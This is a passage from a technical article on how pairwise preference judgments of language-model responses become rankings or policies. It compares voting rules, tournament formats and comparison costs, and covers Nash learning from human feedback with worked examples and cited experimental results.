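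Some baselines are much better than others. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the baseline on 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with a full ranking based on all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking. The worst was o3, the strongest model, at 0.818. About 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order from the full ranking with Gemma as the baseline, and about 21 with o3.

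o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the prompts, and when every model loses to the reference, the verdicts reveal little about which is better. A very weak reference causes the reverse problem, since every model beats it. A preference model that returns a continuous score loses less information this way, because it can still distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one. Even so, these results are a reason to prefer a reference of middling quality, whereas PairRM's default selects one by length.

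### What each rule preserves

A response that beats every other response is called a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule always ranks it first, because no other response can win all its comparisons. Slater's rule and its weighted version also rank it first, because moving it to the top of an order that places it lower removes contradictions with the pairwise verdicts and adds none.

Adding scores doesn't always select the Condorcet winner. If A beat D at 0.55 instead of losing, A would be the Condorcet winner, but its summed score would be only 0.60 against B's 5.69. Borda's rule and Bradley-Terry would also choose B.

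Adding a poor response to the pool can also change which good response wins. If A and B were the only responses, every rule that follows the majority would choose A. When C is added and loses to both, the summed scores become 0.40 for A and 2.74 for B. B moves ahead because it beats C by more than A does. Copeland's rule and both versions of the fewest-contradictions rule still choose A, since a response that loses to all others doesn't affect how these rules order the rest.

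That protection is limited. Under Copeland's rule, A loses its lead when we add D, which loses to B and C but narrowly beats A. No rule that follows the majority when there are only two responses can avoid such effects entirely. In a three-way cycle, the top-ranked response loses to one of the others, so removing the third response reverses the order of those two.

Near-copies can have a larger effect. With two more copies of D in the example, ranking A first would contradict three verdicts and ranking it last would contradict only two, so A drops from first place to last under both versions of the fewest-contradictions rule. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding near-copies should barely change the reward of any existing response, and proves that standard reward learning does not meet this requirement. The requirement is stricter than the usual one in voting theory, which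 applies only to the winner.

A fixed reference avoids both problems, because each reward depends only on its response and the reference. But if the software picks the reference from the candidates, as PairRM's does by default, adding one long, weak response can change every reward.

An overconfident score affects some rules more than others. Suppose the model wrongly gives A a probability of 0.9999 against C instead of 0.55. A's summed score rises from 0.20 to 9.21, which puts it ahead of B. A's average win rate rises only from 52% to 67%, which is below B's 78%, so Bradley-Terry still chooses B. The win counts don't change, since A was already favored over C.

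If a model's scores are all too extreme by the same factor, summed scores and the weighted rule still give the same ranking. PairRanker's confidences are probably about twice the true preference scores, but this doesn't change the MaxLogits ranking. A Bradley-Terry fit is more sensitive because every probability approaches 0 or 1 as the factor grows, which moves the fit towards counting wins.

| Rule | First in the example | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Unaffected by a response that loses to all others | Effect of one overconfident score |
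|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | A and B tie | yes | yes | none |
| Adding scores | B | no | no | unlimited |
| Bradley-Terry on probabilities | B | no | no | limited |
| Fewest contradictions | A | yes | yes | none |
| Contradictions weighted by score | A | yes | yes | can decide the order of that pair |
| Fixed reference | A, B or D | no | yes, if the reference stays the same | unlimited, but only for one response |

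Rules that ignore margins are instead sensitive to small errors near 0.5. If the model gave A a probability of 0.49 against B instead of 0.55, B would have three wins and A only one. A developer therefore has to consider whether the model is more likely to give extreme scores on easy pairs or wrong verdicts on close ones.

### How much the rule matters in practice

Jiang and colleagues compared MaxLogits and MaxWins with their shorter procedure, which makes a single pass through the candidates. The table shows how much each rule improved on the generator's default output, measured by an automatic metric for each task.

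| Task and generator | Single pass | MaxWins | MaxLogits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, PEGASUS | 6.13% | 6.13% | 6.35% |
| News summaries, GPT-3 | 6.45% | 6.35% | 6.64% |
| Sentences from given concepts, T5 | 2.91% | 2.78% | 2.45% |
| Sentences from given concepts, GPT-3 | 24.55% | 23.74% | 26.53% |
| Chinese-to-English translation, Opus-MT | 5.54% | 5.24% | 6.12% |

MaxLogits did best in four of the five rows. Jiang and colleagues call it much better than MaxWins, but the gap is under one point in every row except GPT-3's sentences. More surprisingly, MaxWins never beat the single pass, even though it uses every pair. The extra comparisons seem to have helped only when the rule also used their margins. One plausible reason is that PairRanker is more often right when it is confident, so weighting verdicts by confidence reduces the influence of its mistakes.

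Gupta and Kumar compared several rules for turning language-model judges' pairwise verdicts on the coherence of summaries into a ranking of eight summarisation systems. They measured how well each ranking agreed with a human ranking. For each of the four judges, the rankings from win rate, Bradley-Terry and Copeland's rule had the same correlation with the human ranking. The exact fewest-contradictions order did better for Llama, worse for GPT-4o-mini and equally well for the other two.

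Each of those differences is one pair out of 28. The choice of judge mattered much more. With the win-rate rule, GPT-4o-mini's ranking had 4 pairs in the wrong order and Mistral-Small's had 13. Gupta and Kumar conclude that cycles are more useful for finding articles that need human review than for repairing the ranking.

Liu and colleagues tested CloseSort on tables where cycles were more common. They built 3,600 tables, each comparing seven language models of similar ability on five questions, and 34.7% contained a cycle. The judges scored each response separately, so the cycles came from combining five questions, as in Condorcet's example, and aren't evidence that the judges had cyclic preferences.

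On the tables with cycles, CloseSort came closer than the other rules to the maximum-likelihood order. Its average shortfall was 0.055, compared with 0.071 for Copeland's rule and 0.099 for summed scores. Over all 3,600 tables, however, Copeland's rule was slightly ahead of CloseSort. When there are no cycles or ties, counting wins gives the order that agrees with every verdict. The test measures only how well each rule maximises this likelihood, not whether people would prefer the resulting ranking.

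## How many comparisons are needed

Most of the ranking rules above need a probability for every pair of responses. Four responses take only six comparisons, but the count grows with the square of the number of responses, so developers often compare only some of the pairs.

### Counting the calls

As the number of responses grows, a joint model soon needs many times more calls than an embedding model.

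| Responses | Pairs | Joint model, both orders | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 calls | 4 calls |
| 11 | 55 | 110 calls | 11 calls |
| 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 calls | 64 calls |

These counts understate the difference, because a joint model processes two responses per call. With a prompt of 200 tokens and responses of 500, a joint model processes 1,200 tokens per call and 4.8 million tokens for all 64 responses. An embedding model processes 700 tokens per call, or 44,800 for all 64, and its comparisons add almost no computation.

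A small joint model can still be practical. The compute for one pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the prompt is short, comparing every pair of 11 responses in both orders with PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, takes about as much compute as scoring each response once with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With 64 responses, PairRM needs about six times as much compute as the reward model.

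When a developer compares every pair, no comparison depends on the result of another, so with enough hardware they can all run at once, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Most methods that use fewer comparisons need one result before they can choose the next pair. The table shows how many comparisons each method needs for 64 responses, counting each pair once.

| Method | Comparisons | For 64 responses | Successive rounds | Main assumption |
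|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | $N(N-1)/2$ | 2,016 | 1 | errors largely average out |
| Single pass | $N-1$ | 63 | 63 | one response beats all others |
| Knockout | $N-1$ | 63 | 6 | one response beats all others |
| Merge sort | about $N \log_2 N$ | at most 321 | at most 120 | verdicts are transitive |
| Four random opponents each | $2N$ | 128 | 1 | Bradley-Terry holds |
| Adaptive choice | depends on the margins | varies | many | usually a form of transitivity |

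### A single pass through the candidates

PairRanker's shorter procedure shuffles the $N$ responses, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next response. After $N-1$ comparisons, it returns the last winner. It scores each pair in both orders, so 11 responses take 20 calls instead of the 110 needed to compare every pair. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the same procedure with one call per pair.

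If one response beats all the others, the single pass always finds it, because that response wins as soon as its turn comes and then never loses. Cycles among the other responses make no difference. In the four-response example from the previous section, however, every response loses to at least one other, and the starting order decides the result:

| Starting order | First winner | Second winner | Selected |
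|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | A | D |
| D, A, B, C | D | B | B |
| D, B, A, C | B | A | A |

The first order selects D, which has the lowest summed score of the four. D beats only A, but by then A has eliminated B and C, which would have beaten D. Over all 24 possible orders, the single pass selects A 10 times, B and D 6 times each, and C twice.

Repeating the pass in different orders and choosing the response that wins most often makes the result more stable. Jiang and colleagues also tried this. But two passes through four responses already take six comparisons, enough to compare every pair once.

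Order matters less when the aim is to find any acceptable response. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that comparing all pairs and picking the response with the most wins gives an acceptable response, as long as one exists and the model correctly judges every pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable response. If there are $B$ unacceptable responses, each acceptable one wins at least $B$ comparisons, while an unacceptable one can win at most $B-1$, against the other unacceptable ones.

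The single pass gives the same guarantee with far fewer comparisons. If the model never prefers an unacceptable response to an acceptable one, then once an acceptable response is the current winner, only another acceptable response can replace it. The extra comparisons are therefore useful only if the model makes mistakes or the developer wants the best of several acceptable responses.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the single pass did nearly as well as summing all the scores, using 29 comparisons per input instead of 435. With more comparisons, summed scores eventually did better than repeated single passes. These results are from 2023 and rely on automatic metrics, but they suggest that the first $N-1$ comparisons provide most of the benefit.

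### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament also takes $N-1$ comparisons, but it pairs off the responses in rounds and eliminates half each time. With four responses, the winner has to win two matches, so C and D can't win in the example. Two of the three possible brackets select A, and the third selects B.

The rounds also make a knockout more robust to mistakes than a single pass. The best of $2^m$ responses has to win $m$ matches. If it wins each one with probability $p$, independently of the others, it wins the tournament with probability $p^m$. In a randomly ordered single pass, it may have to win anywhere from one match to $N-1$. Averaging over its possible positions gives these results for $p = 0.9$:

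| Responses | Knockout | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73% | 65% |
| 64 | 53% | 14% |

*Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) shows that, in a special case of tournaments with randomly chosen matches, playing one match per round is the worst format for the strongest player. The paper conjectures that this is true in general and that a balanced bracket is the best format.

Comparing all pairs is even more robust. Suppose the best of 64 responses wins 90% of its comparisons and the others are evenly matched with one another. The best response then wins about 57 of its 63 comparisons and each of the others wins about 31, so another response would rarely come out ahead by chance.

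The formula $p^m$ is only a rough guide. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) calls its version an idealization and notes that accuracy against the opponents the best response meets can differ from average accuracy over all pairs. Later opponents are usually stronger, which lowers the best response's chance of winning. But in a maths problem, many of the candidates may be correct, and the tournament succeeds if any of them wins.

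*PairJudge RM* describes a knockout tournament for maths problems. Solutions with the same final answer form a team, and the judge compares only solutions from different teams. It labels each solution correct or incorrect. If it labels only one correct, that solution advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, both are eliminated. The tournament can stop once all the remaining solutions have the same answer, so it often needs fewer than $N-1$ comparisons.

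The paper tests this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with solutions from three language models. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method selected a correct answer.

| Solutions from | Method | 16 candidates | 32 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | most common answer | 57.0 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | knockout | 61.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
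| Qwen-2.5-7B | most common answer | 77.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | knockout | 80.2 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | most common answer | 70.2 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | knockout | 72.2 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

Going from 16 candidates to 64 raises the maximum number of comparisons from 15 to 63. This improved accuracy by about 5 points for both Llama models but had almost no effect for Qwen. Part of the improvement comes from having more solutions to choose from.

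The knockout averaged 73.0% over the nine settings, compared with 69.4% for the most common answer and 66.3% for the best reward model that scores solutions separately. On the harder Olympiad Bench, it led the most common answer by only about one point and trailed it in two of nine settings, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent.

These results don't show that the tournament itself caused the improvement, because the judge also writes out its reasoning, while the reward models in the comparison only return scores. A Llama-3-8B preference model that also reads pairs but doesn't write out its reasoning averaged 62.4% on MATH-500, the lowest of all the methods.

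### Sorting

Sorting algorithms such as merge sort and heapsort return a full ranking and need roughly $N \log_2 N$ comparisons. They save comparisons by assuming transitivity. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, the algorithm places $a$ above $c$ without comparing them.

When verdicts form a cycle, a sort still returns a ranking, with no sign of the problem. Merge sort sorts each half of a list, then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their top remaining responses. In the four-response example, starting from A, B, C, D gives the ranking A, B, C, D. Starting from D, A, B, C gives B, C, D, A. Response A moves from first place to last, although every verdict stays the same. Each sort makes four comparisons and skips those that would contradict its ranking.

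Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, measured this trade-off in document search. They prompted language models to say which of two passages was more relevant to a query, in both orders, and reranked the top 100 passages from BM25, a standard keyword-based search method. They compared three procedures:

- All pairs takes 4,950 comparisons.
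- Heapsort takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.
- Ten sliding passes take just under 1,000 comparisons. Each pass starts at the bottom of BM25's list and moves the better of two neighbouring passages up.

A sliding pass is essentially PairRanker's single pass, except that it starts from BM25's order instead of a random one. The table gives NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. The language model is FLAN-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters.

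| Test | BM25 alone | All pairs | Heapsort | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 50.6 | 72.4 | 71.9 | 72.7 |
| TREC 2020 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| Average of seven BEIR datasets | 45.2 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 |

Ten passes did about as well as comparing all pairs while using a fifth of the comparisons, partly because they start from a useful order. On Touche, one of the BEIR datasets, BM25 alone scored 44.2, ten passes 37.9 and all pairs 29.7. The language model made the ranking worse, and ten passes, which kept more of BM25's order, lowered the score less. Without Touche, all pairs has the higher average for all three language models that Qin and colleagues tested.

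Reversing the starting order on TREC 2019 barely changed the score for all pairs, but lowered the score for ten passes from 72.7 to 64.8 and for a single pass from 57.6 to 26.0. The single-pass score fell so far because a single pass moves only one passage all the way to the top and leaves the rest close to where they started. When only the first passage counts, which is closer to choosing a single response, reversing the order lowered the score from 78.3 to 71.3. That drop is equivalent to losing the full score on about three of the 43 queries.

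Responses sampled from a language model usually have no useful starting order, so the results obtained with a good initial ranking are probably too optimistic for them.

### Comparing some of the pairs

Another approach is to compare a random subset of pairs and fit Bradley-Terry ratings, which account for the strength of each response's opponents. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) describes a system that compares each candidate solution with four random others and then fits these ratings. All the comparisons can run at once, and their number grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

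The subset of pairs must link all the responses, directly or through others, or the ratings of separate groups can't be compared. The ratings also depend on additivity, because the scores of the omitted pairs have to be inferred. Comparing every response with one reference takes $N-1$ pairs, the fewest that can link them all. In the four-response example, this method selected D, A or B, depending on which response was the reference.

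Adaptive methods use the results so far to choose the next pair. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes several that favour pairs with similar ratings, on the assumption that these are the most informative. Under Bradley-Terry, the information in one verdict about the difference between two rewards is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one response is a 90% favourite, so the even match provides nearly three times as much information. However, position bias also changes the verdict most often when the pair is close.

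The theory of dueling bandits studies adaptive comparison when each verdict is random. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes an algorithm by Falahatgar and colleagues that runs a knockout and repeats each match enough times to limit the risk of a serious mistake. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it finds a response that beats every other with probability at least $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$. The number of comparisons is of the order

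$$\frac{N}{\epsilon^2}\left(1 + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The guarantee requires strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. Define one response's margin over another as its probability of winning minus one half. For three responses ordered from best to worst, the inequality requires the first's margin over the third to be at most the sum of the first's margin over the second and the second's margin over the third. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy both conditions, but the four-response example does not.

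For 64 responses, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the expression is about 100,000, ignoring an unknown constant factor. Most of that total comes from repeating comparisons to estimate probabilities. Repetition makes sense when the verdicts come from people or from a judge that samples its reasoning. For a model such as PairRM, which returns the same score every time, comparing all 4,032 ordered pairs once would take fewer calls.

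### Tournament formats with eight candidates

Two recent papers each compare several formats using eight candidates. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) had GPT-5.2 complete the last move of a chess game by naming a legal destination square. Five GPT-5-mini judges, each assessing a different aspect of the answers, voted on each pair. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, so each comparison took ten calls.

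*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that built GPM) used tournaments to train a language model to plan trips. For each request, the model produced eight plans, and a judge compared them in pairs. The ranking set the rewards for reinforcement learning, from 1 for the best plan to 0 for the worst. The travel column below shows how often the trained model beat the reference plans in the test, excluding ties.

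| Format | Comparisons | Legal chess moves | Travel win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against one reference | 7 | – | 27.8% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% | – |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | about 14 | 72.3% | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | – | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 75.7% | 32.9% |

A Swiss tournament compares responses with similar records in each round and eliminates none. Double elimination removes a response after two losses. The seeded knockout first compares every plan with a reference plan, then uses the results to keep the strongest plans apart in the early rounds.

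Guan and Du conclude that a plain knockout captures most of the signal in the full table. With a quarter of the comparisons, the knockout achieved about 69% of the improvement that comparing all pairs gave over choosing a candidate at random, which was right 57.3% of the time. But 80% of the problems had at least one correct candidate, and the knockout still chose a wrong one on 10% of all problems, compared with 4.3% for all pairs. The knockout therefore failed more than twice as often when a correct answer was available. Reseeding the bracket five times gave accuracies from 68.7% to 71.3%, so an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain the gap.

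The extra comparisons didn't consistently help when the task was to find a strong chess move rather than just a legal one. The knockout did slightly better than Swiss and double elimination with GPT-5.2, but slightly worse than both with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the travel experiment, the seeded knockout did nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons. The test has only 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the differences among the top three formats could be noise. The experiment also measures the trained model's performance rather than the accuracy of the rankings, so it doesn't directly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the two formats rank plans almost equally well.

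A tournament used for reinforcement learning has to rank the losers as well as find a winner. A plain knockout among eight plans leaves the four first-round losers tied, and the comparisons used for seeding help separate them. A scalar or embedding model could do the seeding with less computation, or narrow the field before a joint model makes the final choice. For 64 responses, embedding each one and then comparing every pair of the best eight in both orders would take 120 model calls, instead of the 4,032 needed to compare all 64 that way. The best response can be chosen only if the embedding model ranks it among the eight.

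## The policy that no rival beats

Every response in the four-response table loses to at least one other, so a majority prefers another response to whichever one a ranking rule puts first. A policy can instead mix responses, returning A most of the time and B or D occasionally. One such mixture is, on average, preferred at least as much as any rival.

### A game between two policies

Suppose two players each choose a policy for the same prompt, and each policy produces a response. The first player's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred:

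$$P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The second player gets one minus this. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium when the number of responses is finite. It shows that the best payoff a player can guarantee is the same whether that player chooses first or second. A player who chooses second can copy the opponent's policy and get exactly one half, so choosing second guarantees at least one half and choosing first can't guarantee more than one half. Since the two guarantees are equal, both are one half, and some policy, called the Nash policy, wins at least half the time against every rival.

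If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy always returns it. Otherwise, a policy that always gives the same response loses to whatever beats that response, so the Nash policy has to mix responses. Mixing two isn't enough unless they tie, because the better of the two would beat the mixture. Liu and colleagues, who proved the theorem on majority cycles, also proved that the Nash policy mixes at least three responses when there are no ties and no Condorcet winner.

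The Nash policy has several older names. For a single prompt, it is the maximal lottery of voting theory, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Tsai and colleagues call it the minimax winner, and researchers who study dueling bandits call it the von Neumann winner. "Minimax" is also the name of a voting rule that picks the single option whose worst defeat is smallest. A and B tie under that rule, since each has a 45% chance of winning its worst comparison.

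### Solving the four-response table

In the table, A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats D with probability 0.95, and D beats A with probability 0.55. Let the Nash policy return them with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $d$. None of the three can have an advantage over the mixture, which gives two equations in the margins over one half:

- A neither gains nor loses against the mixture if $0.05\,b = 0.05\,d$, so $b = d$.
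- B neither gains nor loses if $0.45\,d = 0.05\,a$, so $a = 9d$.

The probabilities are therefore 9/11 (about 82%) for A and 1/11 (about 9%) each for B and D. Response C wins only 43% of the time against this mixture, so it gets no probability. For larger tables, a linear program finds the solution.

Oddly, A's share is large because B beats D by a wide margin. If B beat D with probability 0.55 instead of 0.95, each of the three would get one third. D is the only response that beats A, and B beats D so heavily that a small probability of B is enough to remove D's advantage. In the earlier budget example, C likewise gets two thirds of the lottery because the most lopsided vote is between the other two proposals.

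### Which answer would one want?

Summed scores put B first. The table compares always returning B with following the Nash policy.

| Rival | Win rate of B | Win rate of the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 57% |
| D | 95% | 50% |
| One of the four at random | 71% | 52% |

B loses 5 points against A and gains about 40 against C and D. The Nash policy also returns D one time in 11, although B beats D 95% of the time. For a user who sees only one answer, B seems the better choice, especially if the 0.55 for A over B reflects a judge's uncertainty.

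The case for the Nash policy is stronger if C and D are weak candidates that happened to be in the pool. B's high average depends on them, and a majority prefers A to B. Removing C wouldn't change the Nash policy, and extra copies of D would only split D's 9%. Under the fewest-contradictions rules, two extra copies of D moved A from first place to last.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simpler example of the disagreement. Two of five people rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. Borda's rule chooses red, by 7 points to 6. The Nash policy always returns blue, because blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. The paper calls red a counterintuitive result, but choosing red is defensible if the aim is to avoid answers that some people dislike, since two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last.

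### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed the Nash policy as a training target for language models and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. A pairwise preference model supplies the payoffs, so the method needs no scalar reward. As in RLHF, there is a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and both players pay it:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

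With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who choose better options more often but not always. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}$$

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, except that the reward of a response is its win rate against the policy itself. For the four-response table with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium depends heavily on $\tau$:

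| $\tau$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 45% | 4% | 6% |
| 0 | 82% | 9% | 0% | 9% |

With a strong penalty, the opponent's policy stays close to uniform, and B has the highest average win rate against a uniform opponent. The regularized Nash policy can therefore favour the same response as Borda's rule. It favours A only when the penalty is weak enough for C and D to become rare.

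To find this equilibrium, Munos and colleagues introduced an algorithm called Nash-MD, for mirror descent. Each update has two steps, with a step size $\eta$:

1. Move the current policy $\pi_t$ part of the way back to the reference, by taking $\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Raise the probability of responses that do well against this blend: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$.

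The opponent is the blend $\bar\pi_t$ instead of the current policy. A policy that trains against its current self can circle the equilibrium without settling, in which case only the average of all its past versions converges. Storing many versions of a large language model is expensive, so Munos and colleagues wanted the latest policy itself to converge. They prove that after $T$ updates with suitable step sizes,

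$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, this bound takes about 8,000 updates to fall to 0.1, although actual convergence could be faster. The theorem assumes that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every response, that each update is exact, and that the algorithm uses each response's true win rate against the blend.

A language model meets none of these conditions. Its training uses sampled responses and gradient steps, and the blend is approximate because the two models are blended one token at a time. This is easy to do, but the result differs from blending their probabilities for whole responses. Munos and colleagues left the effect of this difference to future work.

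In 2023, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Their best Nash-MD version beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, but they didn't tune either method carefully and say the experiments weren't meant to show that one is superior. More strikingly, a policy trained against itself beat the initial model more often (98.3%) than a policy trained only against that model (94.3%). This is probably because a policy learns little from a weak opponent once it wins almost every comparison.

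### When preferences follow Bradley-Terry

Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward beats all the others. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always returns that response, as a reward-maximising policy would.

With the penalty, the two targets differ because a win rate can't exceed one, however far apart the rewards are. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a good answer or gibberish whose reward is 10 lower. With $\tau = 0.1$, the Nash policy is about 148 times as likely to give the good answer as the gibberish. An RLHF policy with $\beta = 0.4$ has almost the same odds as the Nash policy when two responses have close rewards, but here it is about 70 billion times as likely to give the good answer.

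This difference comes from using probabilities as the payoff. If the payoff is the preference score instead, each response's average payoff is its reward minus a constant, and the equilibrium is exactly the RLHF policy. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) states this for any additive scores.

Munos and colleagues also show that reward and win rate can disagree when the choice of policies is restricted. In one example, three responses have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must return the first exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing only those two gives an average reward of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 from always returning the third. But people prefer the third response to the mixture 50.5% of the time. This happens because the average reward depends on how good the second response is, while the win rate depends only on how often it wins.

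### How diverse the mixture is

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy can represent diverse preferences better than a policy that maximises a reward. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is indifferent between the responses in every other pair. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, and type 3 prefers the third to the second.

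If the types are equally common, the Nash policy returns each response a third of the time. If type 1 becomes slightly rarer, these shares change slightly, whereas a reward maximiser would switch entirely to the first response. If type 1 instead became slightly more common, the reward maximiser would switch to the second.

The shares can change smoothly without matching what people want. If type 1 makes up 60% of the population and the other types 20% each, the Nash policy returns the third response 60% of the time. Type 1 people are indifferent between that response and either of the others. Their only preference is for the second response over the first, and the policy returns those two equally often.

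The diversity also disappears when a Condorcet winner exists. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the unregularized Nash policy gives that answer to everyone. Liu and colleagues argue that such winners are rare, because under the Luce model the probability that one exists approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses. But like their theorem on cycles, this result applies to majority votes among a fixed number of labellers. Under the same model, a Nash policy for the whole population would always return the response with the largest weight.

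*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit. The preference probabilities can be transformed before they are used as payoffs, but no smooth transformation that a model could learn guarantees that the equilibrium will match a chosen target policy, such as one that reflects how opinion is divided. This holds even under Bradley-Terry. A developer who wants proportional representation therefore needs a different objective, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes one called population-proportional alignment.

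### What the payoff has to preserve

Shi and colleagues also ask which transformations keep the good properties of the Nash policy. One such property is Smith consistency. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it, and a method is Smith-consistent if it returns only responses from this set. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the set's only member.

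For a continuous transformation $\Psi$, they show that the equilibrium is Smith-consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

The first condition makes the game fair to both players, and the second makes a losing comparison worth less than a tie. Both probabilities and preference scores qualify. A payoff that counts only wins and losses isn't continuous, but it is Smith-consistent too. The three give different answers for the four-response table:

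| Payoff | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Probability | 82% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Preference score | 88% | 6% | 0% | 6% |

Smith consistency can't help choose between them, because all four responses are in the Smith set. Giving more weight to large margins lowers B's share, for the same reason that B's win over D benefits A.

Margins don't matter when there is a Condorcet winner. If A beat D with probability 0.55 instead of losing, the Nash policy would always return A under all of these payoffs, despite B's much larger wins over C and D. Halpern and colleagues' worst-case bounds, which favour maximal lotteries, are a reason to accept this behaviour when comparisons are the only information, but they don't show that it gives the better answer in a typical case.

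### Errors in close verdicts

Shi and colleagues describe the method as robust because a preference model can get every margin wrong and still identify the Condorcet winner, as long as every probability is on the correct side of one half. They also require the model to rate two identical responses as tied, which a model with position bias won't do unless the developer corrects for order.

A preference model is most likely to pick the wrong winner when two responses are closely matched, and in those cases the Nash policy can change abruptly. As A's probability of beating B falls from 0.55 towards 0.5, the mixture approaches 90% A and 10% B. As soon as the probability drops below 0.5, B beats every other response and its share jumps to 100%. A KL penalty makes this change gradual.

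Errors in the table's probabilities can change the Nash policy much more than they weaken its guarantee. If every probability is within $\delta$ of the truth, no rival can beat the calculated policy with probability above $\tfrac12 + \delta$. Suppose A's true chance of beating B is 0.49 and the model estimates 0.55. The correct policy would always return B, but B beats the calculated mixture only 55% of the time. An error in a close comparison can therefore change nearly every answer users see while reducing the policy's win rate only slightly.

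### A Markov chain instead of a game

Koriyama and Liang object that the Nash policy is too pessimistic as a training target, because it prepares for an opponent who knows the policy and picks the best reply. Someone using a chatbot usually faces no such opponent. They propose to improve responses by repeated replacement. Given a current response $y$, the next response $y'$ is drawn with probability

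$$T(y \to y') \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{s(y', y)}$$

where $s(y', y)$ can be the preference score of the new response over the current one. This defines a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. After many replacements, the distribution of responses settles down, and this long-run distribution is the training target.

If scores are additive, the current response multiplies every candidate's weight by the same factor, which cancels, so the chain reaches the RLHF policy in a single step. In general, Koriyama and Liang prove that each step shrinks the distance to the long-run distribution by at least a fixed factor, and that convergence is faster when scores are closer to additive. When scores are nearly additive, the first step is approximately RLHF with each response's average score as its reward, and the second step adds most of the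 correction for the non-additive part.

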